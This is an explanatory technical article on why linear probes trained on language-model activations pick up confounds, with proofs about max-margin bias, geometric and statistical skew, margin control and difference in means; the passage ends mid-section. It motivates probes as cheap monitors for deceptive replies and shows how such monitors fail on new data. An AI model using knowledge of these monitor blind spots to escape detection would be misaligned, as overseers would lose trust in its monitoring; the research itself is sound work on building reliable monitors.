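# Why trained probes pick up the most prominent correlate of a label

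## What a probe is and how it can learn the wrong feature

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to detect a property of the input or output, such as whether a statement is true or a reply is deceptive. Training changes only the probe, not the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a tool for studying what each layer of a network contributes. In the image-recognition networks it examined, the classes became easier to separate with each deeper layer. Interest has since spread to monitoring language models, partly because probes need little extra compute. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) points out that a probe reuses numbers the model computes anyway, so it needs only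 a fraction of the compute of running a second model as a monitor.

Training examples that differ in the property of interest usually differ in other ways too, and a probe can learn to separate them by one of those other differences. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suspected that this had happened with earlier probes for truthfulness, which failed even on simple statements containing the word "not".

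### Activations, directions and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which often contains several thousand numbers. To get a single vector h for a whole passage at a given layer, researchers usually take the last token's activation or average the activations of all the tokens.

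Individual numbers in h seldom correspond to anything a person can name, so interpretability researchers work with directions. A direction is a vector u of length one, and the dot product u · h measures how far the activation lies along it. A feature is any property that the network represents, and it has a feature direction if changing only that property moves the activation along one fixed line. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that concepts take this form. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states it as the view that concepts form linear subspaces of a model's representations. Experiments support the hypothesis for many concepts, but it remains unconfirmed for the rest.

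A linear probe gives each activation a score:

s(h) = w · h + b

Here w is the probe direction, a vector as long as h, and b is a single number that sets the threshold. The probe answers "yes" when the score is above zero. Logistic regression, the usual way to find w and b, converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), and minimises the logistic loss over n labelled examples:

L(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ s(hᵢ))) + λ‖w‖²

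The label yᵢ is +1 for examples of the concept and −1 for the others. An example with a score 5 away from zero adds about 0.007 to the sum if it is on the correct side and about 5 if it is on the wrong side. An example with a score of zero adds about 0.69. The last term is a penalty that keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength. The loss depends on the concept only through the labels, so any other property that gives the same labels on the training examples fits them equally well.

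Difference in means, a simpler method that involves no optimisation, takes as its probe direction the mean activation of the positive class minus that of the negative class, and it treats features unrelated to the label differently from logistic regression:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

### Spanish code and English prose

Suppose a team wants to train a probe to distinguish code from prose. It gathers a few thousand passages of each, but all the code comes from a Spanish-speaking company and has Spanish comments and variable names, while all the prose is in English. The training data therefore contain no code with English comments and variable names, and no Spanish prose.

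| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Aligned: in the training data, label +1 | Conflict: missing from the training data |
| Prose | Conflict: missing from the training data | Aligned: in the training data, label −1 |

Language is a confound here, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not everywhere the team will use the probe. The confound agrees with the label in aligned examples and disagrees with it in conflict examples. This distinction comes from work on biased image datasets. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) call a sample bias-aligned if a rule based on the unintended attribute classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule gets it wrong.

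A simplified model of the activations makes the difficulty exact. Let c be +1 for code and −1 for prose, and let l be +1 for Spanish and −1 for English. Suppose each feature shifts the activation along its own direction, from a common midpoint m:

h = m + c u_code + l u_lang

With the threshold at the midpoint, the score becomes c (w · u_code) + l (w · u_lang). In the training data c and l are always equal, so the score is c times the sum of the two dot products, and only that sum affects how well the probe fits the labels. A probe with a sensitivity of 2 to code and 0 to language fits as well as one with the two numbers swapped, or one with a sensitivity of 1 to each. The penalty, the training procedure and the noise in real activations determine which of these probes training produces, and none of them is connected to what the team meant by the label.

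The two probes disagree on conflict examples. English code scores (w · u_code) − (w · u_lang), which is positive only if the probe is more sensitive to code than to language. Otherwise, the probe classifies English code as prose and Spanish prose as code. A language model fine-tuned on only these two kinds of passage sorted new ones by language.

### Why an ordinary test does not expose the problem

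The standard check is to set aside a random fifth of the examples, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the held-out fifth. In the running example, the held-out fifth consists of Spanish code and English prose, like the training data. A probe for code and a probe for Spanish return the same answer on every passage in it, so no statistic computed from those answers can distinguish them. Ten times as much data from the same sources would not help.

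Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate the same thing with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network classifies new images of this kind very well, but its performance drops to random guessing when the researchers control for location, because it had learned where the shapes appear. The network could have solved the original test using shape, location or even the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller.

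When the concept and the confound overlap imperfectly, held-out data only partly exposes the problem. If 90% of the code were Spanish and 90% of the prose English, a probe that relied on language alone would reach 90% accuracy on held-out data, and the team would probably notice the shortfall. A probe that mixed the two features could show no shortfall. Klein (2026) gives a short proof in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 for the concept and 0 otherwise, let N be 1 when the confound is present and 0 otherwise, and compare the scores T and T + αN, with 0 < α < 1. Under the mixture, every positive example scores at least 1 and every negative example at most α, so both scores rank all positives above all negatives. Both therefore have a perfect AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one.

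With α = 0.8 in the running example, English prose scores 0, Spanish prose 0.8, English code 1 and Spanish code 1.8. A threshold halfway between the two kinds of passage in the original training data is 0.9, so aligned examples are 0.9 away from it and conflict examples only 0.1. Every code passage still scores higher than every prose passage, but a little noise would push many conflict examples to the wrong side of the threshold. Translating a program's comments from English into Spanish would also raise its "code" score by 0.8, almost as much as the difference of 1 between prose and code in the same language.

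Klein tested real probes by editing only the confound. One setting used short biographies of surgeons and nurses, with training data in which gender matched the occupation's stereotype 90% of the time. This is close to the dataset's natural rate, since 85% of its surgeons are men and 91% of its nurses are women. Of 70 probes on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, 65 were statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC. Swapping pronouns, gendered nouns and first names moved these 65 probes' occupation scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. One weakness of the design is that the language model that wrote the edits was also one of the two models that checked them, though swapping pronouns leaves less room for error than most rewriting.

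### Confounds, distractors and shortcuts

Activations also vary in ways unrelated to the label. Suppose half of the passages in each class are in capital letters. Capitals may change the activations a lot, but they don't help predict whether a passage is code. A prominent feature that is independent of the label is a distractor.

A distractor can still affect a probe's weights. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels on a brain. The first records the signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and the second records the heartbeat alone, x₂ = d. The best linear classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights (1, −1), and recovers s exactly. It puts as much weight on the second channel as on the first, so anyone who read the weights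 as a map of where the signal is would wrongly conclude that the second channel contains it.

According to *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), the best weight vector is at right angles to the distractor, so its direction depends largely on the distractor and much less on the signal. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) extends this argument to concept activation vectors, which are probe directions that researchers use to represent a concept inside a network.

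A probe that cancels a distractor classifies correctly, but its weight vector is a poor guide to how the network represents the concept. If a probe relies on a confound instead, it misclassifies conflict examples, and may do so with high confidence.

A confound that a trained classifier relies on is a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term "shortcut learning", which they proposed as a common name for problems that researchers had described separately as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They also give an example from outside computing, in which rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze were smelling the paint. Many papers use "spurious feature" to mean much the same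 thing. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats the two terms as largely synonymous, though "spurious" tends to refer to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model picks up easily.

### Three things a probe may be for

Whether relying on a confound counts as a failure depends on what the probe is for, and people discussing probes often conflate three purposes.

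Sometimes a team only needs to classify more data like its training data. If it will only ever see Spanish code and English prose, language is good evidence for telling them apart, and a probe that ignored it would discard useful information.

More often the probe has to work on new data, where the old correlation may not hold. A deception probe trained on scripted role-play, for example, must work on unscripted conversations. Conflict examples are important in these cases, because accuracy on familiar data is a weak guide to accuracy on new data. For this reason, Bajwa and Poesio base their conclusions on test sets that differ from the training data.

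A researcher may instead want the direction that represents the concept, to study how the network uses it or to change the network's behaviour by adding the direction to its activations (steering). A probe can be accurate, even on new data, without finding this direction. In the two-channel example, the weights (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly, but the measurements move along (1, 0) when the signal changes. Haufe and colleagues illustrate the difference with a surgeon, who needs to know where a brain function sits before cutting, and a brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient, which only has to read the patient's intention accurately. Finding a direction also doesn't show that the network uses it, because a probe can read out information that plays no part in the model's own predictions. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* cites experiments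 that test for this by removing a decodable direction and measuring how much the model's performance changes.

### What "salient" means

The usual explanation of why a probe learns one feature rather than another is that the learned feature is more salient. Papers use "salient" and near-synonyms such as "available", "strong" and "easy" for several different quantities.

Marks and Tegmark call a feature salient when the activations have a large variance along its direction. Salience can also be measured by the mean difference that a feature causes, which is the average activation of passages that have the feature minus the average of those that lack it, with all other features balanced. Balancing is needed because the raw difference between the class means can include the effects of other features. In the Spanish-code training data, it is the effect of code plus the effect of Spanish.

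Variance and mean difference can rank features in opposite orders. A feature that is present in a fraction p of passages and shifts the activation by a distance D contributes a variance of p(1 − p)D². A marker that appears in 1% of passages and shifts the activation by 10 units contributes a variance of about 1. A feature that appears in half of the passages and shifts the activation by only 4 units contributes 4, so it ranks above the marker by variance but below it by mean difference.

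A third measure of salience is how quickly a network learns a feature, which depends on the training process as well as the activations. Nam and colleagues trained networks to name handwritten digits in images where colour agreed with the digit 99% of the time. Accuracy on a balanced test set fell to 50%, compared with 96% for a network trained without the correlation. When they swapped the roles, training the network to name the colour with the digit as the confound, accuracy stayed at almost 100%. They concluded that colour is easier to learn than shape. The learning curves fit that conclusion, since the loss on images where colour matched the digit dropped quickly to near zero, while the loss on images where it didn't rose at first. But if "salient" means "learned first", the claim that classifiers learn the most salient feature first is true by definition. Variance and mean difference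 avoid this problem because anyone can compute them before training a probe.

Hermann and colleagues controlled a feature's prominence by multiplying its contribution to the input by a scaling factor. Networks with hidden nonlinear layers favoured the scaled-up feature, sometimes even when it predicted the label less well than its rival. Linear models, which include linear probes, showed relatively little of this bias. However, their measure counts only reliance beyond that of the statistically optimal classifier, which uses both features when both carry information. Their training data also included examples where the two features conflicted, so one feature could predict the label better than the other. For a probe trained only on Spanish code and English prose, both features predict the label equally well.

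## Theory: why logistic regression uses a correlated feature it does not need

Logistic regression may give weight to a confound because the confound improves its predictions. It also gives weight to confounds when the concept alone would classify every training example correctly. In that case, many probes fit the labels perfectly, and the confound gets weight because of how training selects one of them.

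### When the confound adds information

Suppose the activations encode only noisily whether a passage is code. Along the code direction, code passages centre on +1 and prose passages on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold at zero classifies 84% of passages correctly. Suppose also that language agrees with the label in 90% of passages, independently of the noise. The most accurate classifier adds the log-odds of code from each feature. A reading of x along the code direction contributes 2x, and language contributes ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ +2.2 if the passage is Spanish and −2.2 if it is English.

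This classifier is right on 93% of passages, but its accuracy on conflict examples falls from 84% to 46%, because an English passage now needs a reading above 1.1 to count as code. Logistic regression moves towards this classifier as the data grow, and a better optimiser would only get there sooner. The remedy is to weaken the correlation in the training data. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, note that earlier work on shortcut learning mostly covers cases like this one, where the best classifier for the training data uses the shortcut.

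In some classification tasks, a feature correlates with the label but adds no information once another feature is known. For example, a bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird, whatever the background. Classifiers trained on such tasks still rely on the background.

### Separable data and the max-margin direction

Training data are linearly separable if some linear probe classifies every example correctly. Separability is common when activations have many dimensions. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out that data with far more dimensions than examples are separable with high probability. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that labelled activations from language models are often nearly separable.

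On separable data, the logistic loss without its penalty term has no minimum. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains that scaling up the weights and threshold of any probe that separates the classes brings the loss closer to zero without reaching it. The weights therefore grow for as long as training continues. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) contrasts this with the case where the classes overlap so that the loss is strongly convex, and training settles on a single finite solution. Scaling the weights and threshold together changes no classification, so the direction in which the weights grow is what matters on separable data.

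Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step downhill on the loss, determines that direction. Each step adds up the vectors yᵢhᵢ, each multiplied by 1 / (1 + exp(yᵢ s(hᵢ))), the probability the probe currently gives to the wrong answer. If yᵢ s(hᵢ) is 1 for one example and 2 for another, these factors are 0.27 and 0.12. Once the probe's weights have grown tenfold, the scores are 10 and 20, and the first example's factor is about 22,000 times the second's. Late in training, almost all of the movement comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and it pushes the boundary away from them.

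Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where this ends. The direction of the weights converges to the max-margin direction, the one that leaves the largest gap between the classes' closest points. The same direction comes from minimising

‖w‖ subject to yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i

and the distance from the boundary to the closest point is then 1/‖w‖. Researchers call this an implicit bias, because nothing in the loss asks for a wide margin. Puli and colleagues cite later proofs of similar results for Adam and RMSProp, two common variants of gradient descent.

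The weight vector converges to the max-margin direction very slowly. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), the error shrinks as 1/log t in the number of steps t, for any starting weights and any small enough step size. At that rate, going from a thousand steps to a million would only halve the error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly an increase in the length of the weight vector, with a slow rotation towards the max-margin direction.

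*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the wide margin of logistic regression to explain why it generalises well, since standard bounds limit the error of classifiers with large margins. Those bounds concern new examples from the same distribution as the training data, so they apply equally well to a probe that separates Spanish from English.

The constraint also explains why probes put weight on prominent features. To bring an example to a score of 1 using a feature that shifts the activation by a distance D, a probe needs a weight of 1/D, so a feature with three times the shift needs a third of the weight. Minimising ‖w‖ therefore favours features with a large mean difference, whatever they represent.

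### Three small training sets

The introduction's model of code and language is enough to work this out exactly. It gives each activation two coordinates, its position along the code direction and its position along the language direction. Language shifts the activation three times as far as code does, so Spanish code sits at (1, 3) and English code at (1, −3). Prose mirrors code, with English prose at (−1, −3) and Spanish prose at (−1, 3), so by symmetry the threshold is at zero.

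| Positive training examples (negatives mirrored) | Max-margin weights | Score of English code at (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.8 |
| (1, 3) and (2, −3) | (0.67, 0.11) | 0.33 |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 1 |

When the training data contains only Spanish code and English prose, the max-margin probe gives language three times the weight of code. Language also varies three times as much, so it supplies 0.9 of the score of 1 that Spanish code receives. English code scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the probe classifies it as prose. In general, if the code shift is a and the language shift is b, language supplies b²/(a² + b²) of the score, so its share rises with the square of its shift.

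After we add English code at (2, −3), a passage with an unusually strong code signal, language alone no longer separates the classes. The code coordinate still separates them perfectly, and weights of (1, 0) would give a margin of 1. But the max-margin probe keeps some weight on language because this widens the margin to 1.48. This probe classifies English code at (1, −3) correctly, with a third of the score that Spanish code gets, but it would misclassify any English code with a code coordinate below 0.5.

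If the English code sits at (1, −3) instead, any weight on language raises the score of one code passage and lowers that of the other by the same amount. The smallest weights that give both a score of 1 are (1, 0), so the weight on language is zero.

### A lemma for the general case

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this is a general pattern. They wanted to know whether probes are a sound basis for methods that erase a concept from a network, so their lemma gives the probe favourable conditions:

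- The activation splits cleanly into concept coordinates and other coordinates, and the network is frozen.
- The concept coordinates alone separate the classes perfectly, with the threshold at zero.
- Among the margin points, the training examples closest to the boundary of the best concept-only probe, some direction in the other coordinates also separates the classes.

Under these conditions, the max-margin probe gives non-zero weight to the other coordinates. The confound needs to agree with the label only on the margin points, which may be just a few examples.

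The proof starts from the best concept-only probe w, scaled so that the margin points score exactly 1, and rotates it slightly towards the confound without changing its length. After a rotation by a small angle θ, a margin point scores

cos θ + ‖w‖ β sin θ

where β is how far the point lies along the confound direction, on the correct side. The cosine falls by only about θ²/2, while the second term grows in proportion to θ, so for a small enough angle the score rises above 1. Examples that were not margin points scored more than 1 to begin with, and a small enough rotation cannot pull them down to 1. The rotated probe has a wider margin than the concept-only probe, which therefore cannot be the max-margin probe. In the training set with (1, 3) and (2, −3), the best rotation is about 9.5 degrees.

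The argument requires only that β be positive, so even a faint confound receives some weight. The lemma does not determine how much weight, or whether the probe will misclassify anything. Puli and colleagues give an example of a classifier that puts weight on the shortcut and still reaches 100% test accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues also prove the converse, though only for concepts that occupy a single dimension. In that case, the confound gets weight only if it separates the margin points, so one added example can remove the weight entirely. If a dataset held thousands of passages at (1, 3) and (2, −3), with their mirror images, adding a single English code passage at (1, −3) would bring the max-margin weight on language to exactly zero.

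### Geometric skew

The lemma leaves open what makes the confound's share large or small. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, using tasks designed to be easy. In these tasks, the concept fully predicts the label, the confound takes only two values, and the two are independent within each class. If the concept takes only the values +1 and −1, the training data form four points, like the set with (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the max-margin classifier ignores the confound. But classifiers trained on real images with the same four groups rely on it.

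Nagarajan and colleagues argue that real examples vary in difficulty, and a larger sample contains harder ones. They trained max-margin classifiers to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and found that the weight vector grew longer with more training images. Conflict examples are a small minority, so separating them by the concept alone takes a much shorter weight vector than separating the whole dataset. They call this difference in length a geometric skew. A classifier can therefore use the confound for the aligned majority and a short concept vector for the conflict minority. If the combined vector is shorter than that of a concept-only classifier, the max-margin solution uses the confound.

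Let r be the length needed for the conflict examples divided by the length needed for all examples, in both cases using only the concept. For a confound with values +1 and −1, they prove that its weight w_c satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_c ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the confound in an example with a score of 1 lowers the score by at least 1.2, which is enough to change the answer. If r is 0.8, the weight is at most 0.25, and the same flip lowers the score by at most 0.5. When r is above 0.25, the lower bound is negative, so it does not guarantee a positive weight.

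To test this account, they added a two-valued "background colour" to the digits and reversed its relationship with the label at test time. The max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as they strengthened the correlation in training. They observed the growth in length in the data but did not derive it, so the account applies only to data that show this pattern. A probe builder could check for it by fitting concept-only probes to samples of different sizes, but would need some way to isolate the concept.

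### Statistical skew

Geometric skew depends on where the training points lie, so duplicating them does not change it. When gradient descent stops after a finite time, the classifier it learns also depends on how many examples there are of each kind, an effect Nagarajan and colleagues call statistical skew.

The four-point dataset isolates it, because the max-margin solution there ignores the confound. Let p be the fraction of aligned examples, a the concept's contribution to the score of a correctly labelled example and s the confound's contribution when it agrees with the label. Aligned examples then score a + s and conflict examples a − s. With an exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss at high scores, the average loss is

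p exp(−(a + s)) + (1 − p) exp(−(a − s))

For any value of a, this is smallest when s = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 1.1 for p = 0.9. Gradient descent brings s close to this value and keeps it there, while a grows roughly as the logarithm of training time. The confound's share of the score falls to zero only because the concept's contribution keeps growing. When a reaches 10, the average loss is about 0.00003 and the confound still contributes 1.1.

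Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds of the same form for the wider class of easy tasks without geometric skew. The ratio of the confound's contribution to the concept's shrinks as 1/ln t, times a factor that rises with p from zero at p = 0.5. In their simulation with 2,048 examples, the confound's relative weight appeared to level off after long training at a value that depended on p.

In the four-point dataset, this kind of skew does limited harm. Conflict examples score a − 1.1, so the probe classifies them correctly once a exceeds 1.1. But the probe can fail if the confound is stronger in use than it was in training. When a is 10, a confound at ten times its training strength contributes 11, which outweighs the concept's 10. For example, a probe trained on code with a few Spanish comments could be applied to a program with long passages of Spanish documentation.

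To show that the effect isn't limited to linear models, they trained neural networks on images with equal numbers of aligned and conflict examples, and then on the same images with the aligned ones duplicated to a ratio of ten to one. Duplicating images doesn't change the geometry, but the networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the confound.

### How noise lets a probe memorise the conflict examples

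Because activations have thousands of dimensions, a few well-placed conflict examples are not enough to stop a probe from relying on language, even though two-dimensional examples suggest they are.

Puli and colleagues simulated 1,000 training examples, each with 300 coordinates. One coordinate, the concept, equals the label, which is +1 or −1. Another, the confound, is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The other 298 are independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Without the noise, this would be another four-point dataset, and the max-margin probe would ignore the confound.

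A linear model trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss reached 100% training accuracy. On test data in which the confound agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was still under 40% after 50,000 passes through the training data, when the training loss was around one billionth. The model classified about 90% of new examples correctly when the confound agreed with the label but only about 30% when it disagreed, although it fitted every training example of both kinds.

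The probe fitted the 100 or so exceptions by using their noise. In 298 dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal. The dot product of a noise vector with itself is about 298, while its dot product with another example's noise is typically about 17 in magnitude. A small weight along the noise of one English code passage therefore raises that passage's score a lot and barely changes the others. The probe can use language for the 900 or so aligned examples and correct the exceptions one by one. This takes a shorter weight vector than using the concept, whose coordinate is only a tenth the size of the language coordinate. New conflict examples have different noise, so the corrections don't carry over and the probe classifies them by language.

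The theorem behind the simulation covers data of this form with n examples, k of them conflict examples, d dimensions and a confound scaled by B. It states that constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ exist such that, if

n > N₀, 0 < k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and B > C₂ √(d/k)

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the max-margin probe depends more on the confound than on the concept. New conflict examples then get the right answer at most half the time. So the danger grows when conflict examples are few compared with the number of dimensions and the confound is prominent, here in the sense of mean difference. A corollary shows that this can happen with fewer dimensions than examples, as in the simulation. The common precaution of collecting more examples than dimensions is therefore not enough.

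The proof assumes noise that is independent and equally large in every direction. Real activations tend to vary much more along some directions than others, which leaves less room for fingerprints than the number of dimensions suggests. On the other hand, the simulation gives the probe a noise-free copy of the label, which real activations rarely contain.

### Equal margins as a remedy

If maximizing the margin causes the problem, changing the loss should help. A max-margin probe must score every example at least 1 on its correct side, but it may score aligned examples far higher. In the Puli simulation, a probe that uses only the concept coordinate gives every example the same positive score on its correct side. Puli and colleagues prove that, with fewer dimensions than examples, any linear classifier that does this must put all of its weight on the concept.

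They then designed four losses, called margin control, that penalise scores for being too high as well as too low. The simplest adds λ|s(h)|² to the logistic loss of each example. Earlier work had introduced this penalty for other reasons, under the name spectral decoupling. All four losses did better than the ordinary logistic loss in the simulation. They also trained image and text classifiers on three standard datasets with known shortcuts: hair colour confounded with gender in CelebA, bird type with background in Waterbirds, and toxicity with mentions of demographic groups in CivilComments. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, where a group is a combination of label and shortcut. It shows results for training settings chosen using a validation set with group labels and using one with only class labels.

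| Dataset | Logistic loss, group labels | Margin control, group labels | Logistic loss, class labels only | Margin control, class labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Margin control helped on every dataset, but the worst group's error rate was still at least 17%. The figures are means over only two runs, and they come from full networks rather than probes on frozen activations. They support the idea that unequal margins contribute to shortcut learning, but leave much of it unexplained.

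Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the drive for wide margins is not the only reason models rely on shortcut features. They studied linear networks trained with squared loss, which penalises any departure from the target values +1 and −1 and so does not reward larger margins. They prove that as the strength of the squared margin-control penalty goes to infinity, the direction learned with the logistic loss converges to the one learned with squared loss, so if squared loss favours the confound, logistic loss with strong margin control does too.

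In their model, the training data consist of clusters of points with random variation inside each cluster, and the majority clusters are the ones in which the confound agrees with the label. Applying their formula to code and language with equal shifts of 1, and with language agreeing with the label in 90% of passages, gives these weights:

| Noise variance within clusters | Accuracy using the code coordinate alone | Weights on (code, language) |
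|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% | (0.97, 0.02) |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | (0.81, 0.14) |
| 1 | 84% | (0.40, 0.24) |

With almost no noise, the weights barely depend on how many examples each cluster has. As the noise grows, language gains weight in proportion to its agreement with the label. This dependence on noise reconciles the paper with the proof by Puli and colleagues, in which the concept coordinate is noise-free, so equal scores are attainable. It also suggests a simpler explanation for part of what Lim and colleagues attribute to "learning the label itself". When the noise variance is 1, the code coordinate makes mistakes that language can correct, so the best classifier for the training data uses both. The middle row is harder to explain this way, because the concept there is almost perfect and language still gets about a sixth as much weight.

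Their analysis also covers the speed of learning. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For a linear model, it is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output that the model learns independently of one another, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue. If language shifts the activation three times as far as code, agrees with the label 90% of the time and the clusters are tight, the fastest pattern lies along a direction that is nearly pure language, with components of 0.27 on code and 0.96 on language. The model learns it about 29 times as fast as the other pattern, which separates code from language.

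A larger shift makes a cluster's direction faster to learn but can reduce its weight after convergence. The theory applies to linear networks and idealised clusters, but in a pretrained image network, shortcut labels also aligned more closely than true labels with the fastest-learned patterns.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues' results seem to contradict the claim that linear probes favour prominent features. They found little bias towards a scaled-up feature in linear models. They also derived the bias mathematically for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and proved that linear networks don't have it.

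"On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning" separates two properties of a feature. Predictivity is the probability that the feature's sign matches the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the feature, and scaling a feature up makes it more available. In one experiment, the concept predicted the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut predicted it 85% of the time but was scaled up 64 times. The bias towards the shortcut grew with the depth of the network. In the paper's theory, when two features are equally predictive, a ReLU network is always biased towards the more available one.

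In the experiments with linear models, predictivities are 90% and below, so the classes overlap and, unlike in the separable case, the logistic loss has a finite minimum. That minimum doesn't depend on scale, because multiplying a feature by 64 divides its best weight by 64 and leaves every score unchanged. Scale matters when the classes are separable or a penalty limits the weights, because the loss alone then no longer determines the solution.

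Hermann and colleagues' theorem for linear networks defines a model's sensitivity to a feature as how much the pattern of its outputs changes when that feature is rescaled, ignoring any change in overall size. In their approximation, the linear kernel has a single pattern, a score that weights each feature in proportion to its average shift. Rescaling a feature changes this score only by a constant factor, so the measured sensitivity is zero for both features. But the score itself still depends more on the prominent feature. If two features are equally predictive and one has three times the scale, it gets three times the weight and contributes nine times as much to the output, just as language does for the probe trained only on (1, 3) and its mirror image. The theorem therefore does not show that a linear probe will ignore a prominent confound. Hermann and colleagues do establish that nonlinear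 networks have an additional bias, which is relevant to the network that produces the activations as well as to nonlinear probes.

### What penalties and early stopping do

Probe builders usually add an L2 penalty (the λ‖w‖² term in the logistic loss) or stop training early. Neither removes the bias, and in simple cases both make it worse.

The L2 penalty gives separable data a finite solution. A very weak penalty gives nearly the max-margin direction. A very strong one keeps the weights so close to zero that every example counts equally, and the direction becomes the average of the vectors yᵢhᵢ. With balanced classes, that is the direction of the difference in means. Gradient descent starting from zero weights takes its first step in the same direction, so stopping very early also gives that direction. Puli and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent more generally follows the path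 of solutions obtained by varying the strength of the L2 penalty.

In the four-point dataset, 90% of the code is at (1, 3), 10% is at (1, −3), and the prose is mirrored. The average direction is (1, 2.4), and a probe with these weights gives English code a score of 1 − 7.2 = −6.2. Minimising the penalised loss exactly shows that the probe classifies all passages correctly when λ is below about 0.043. Above that, it misclassifies every conflict example, even though these examples are in its training data and the code coordinate separates code from prose perfectly. A strong penalty favours the feature with the larger shift because that feature needs less weight to reduce the loss.

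The probe's errors on 10% of the training set would at least alert the team. In higher dimensions, a probe can avoid these training errors by memorising noise. Puli and colleagues found that the linear model still relied on the shortcut when they added an L2 penalty. A stronger penalty discourages memorising, but it also favours the prominent feature.

Researchers usually choose the λ that gives the best accuracy on a validation set. Gao and colleagues tested this on six language models and six datasets. Tuning the penalty raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points across layers, compared with an untuned penalty, and made the probe directions more stable. When they removed a random fifth of the examples and retrained, the typical cosine similarity between directions was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without. But every split came from the same sources, so a confound can increase accuracy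 and stability as easily as the concept can.

Puli and colleagues trained full networks on CelebA and found that the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay, which is closely related to the L2 penalty. The best model came from an early stage of training with large values of both, when its loss was about the same on aligned and conflict examples. They interpret this as a form of margin control, because large values make training unstable and prevent it from maximising the margin. But they found this model using validation data that identified the conflict examples. When they chose settings using class labels alone, worst-group accuracy fell from 72.8% to 57.5%.

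Weighting the conflict examples more heavily has a similar limitation. Weights change how quickly gradient descent corrects a statistical skew, but they don't move any points, so on separable data the max-margin direction stays the same. Removing aligned examples until the groups are equal changes the geometry, but leaves a smaller dataset that is easier to memorise.

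## Theory: what difference in means removes and what it keeps

Difference in means picks up less of an unwanted feature than logistic regression does when the feature is a distractor, which averaging removes, or a confound much fainter than the concept. Researchers often prefer it because they expect it to pick up fewer unwanted features, but a prominent confound affects it more than it affects logistic regression.

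### What the mean difference contains

In the introduction's model, each feature shifts the activation along its own direction. With any number of features, the model becomes

h = m + Σₖ zₖ uₖ + ε

where zₖ is the amount of feature k in the passage, uₖ is its feature direction and ε is noise that averages to zero in both classes. Subtracting the mean of the negative class from the mean of the positive class gives

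μ₊ − μ₋ = Σₖ gₖ uₖ, with gₖ = E[zₖ | +] − E[zₖ | −]

The number gₖ is the feature's mean gap, the difference between its average amounts in the two classes. The concept is one of the features in the sum, and the feature directions need not be at right angles. The formula assumes that the effects of features add up, which may be only approximately true of real activations.

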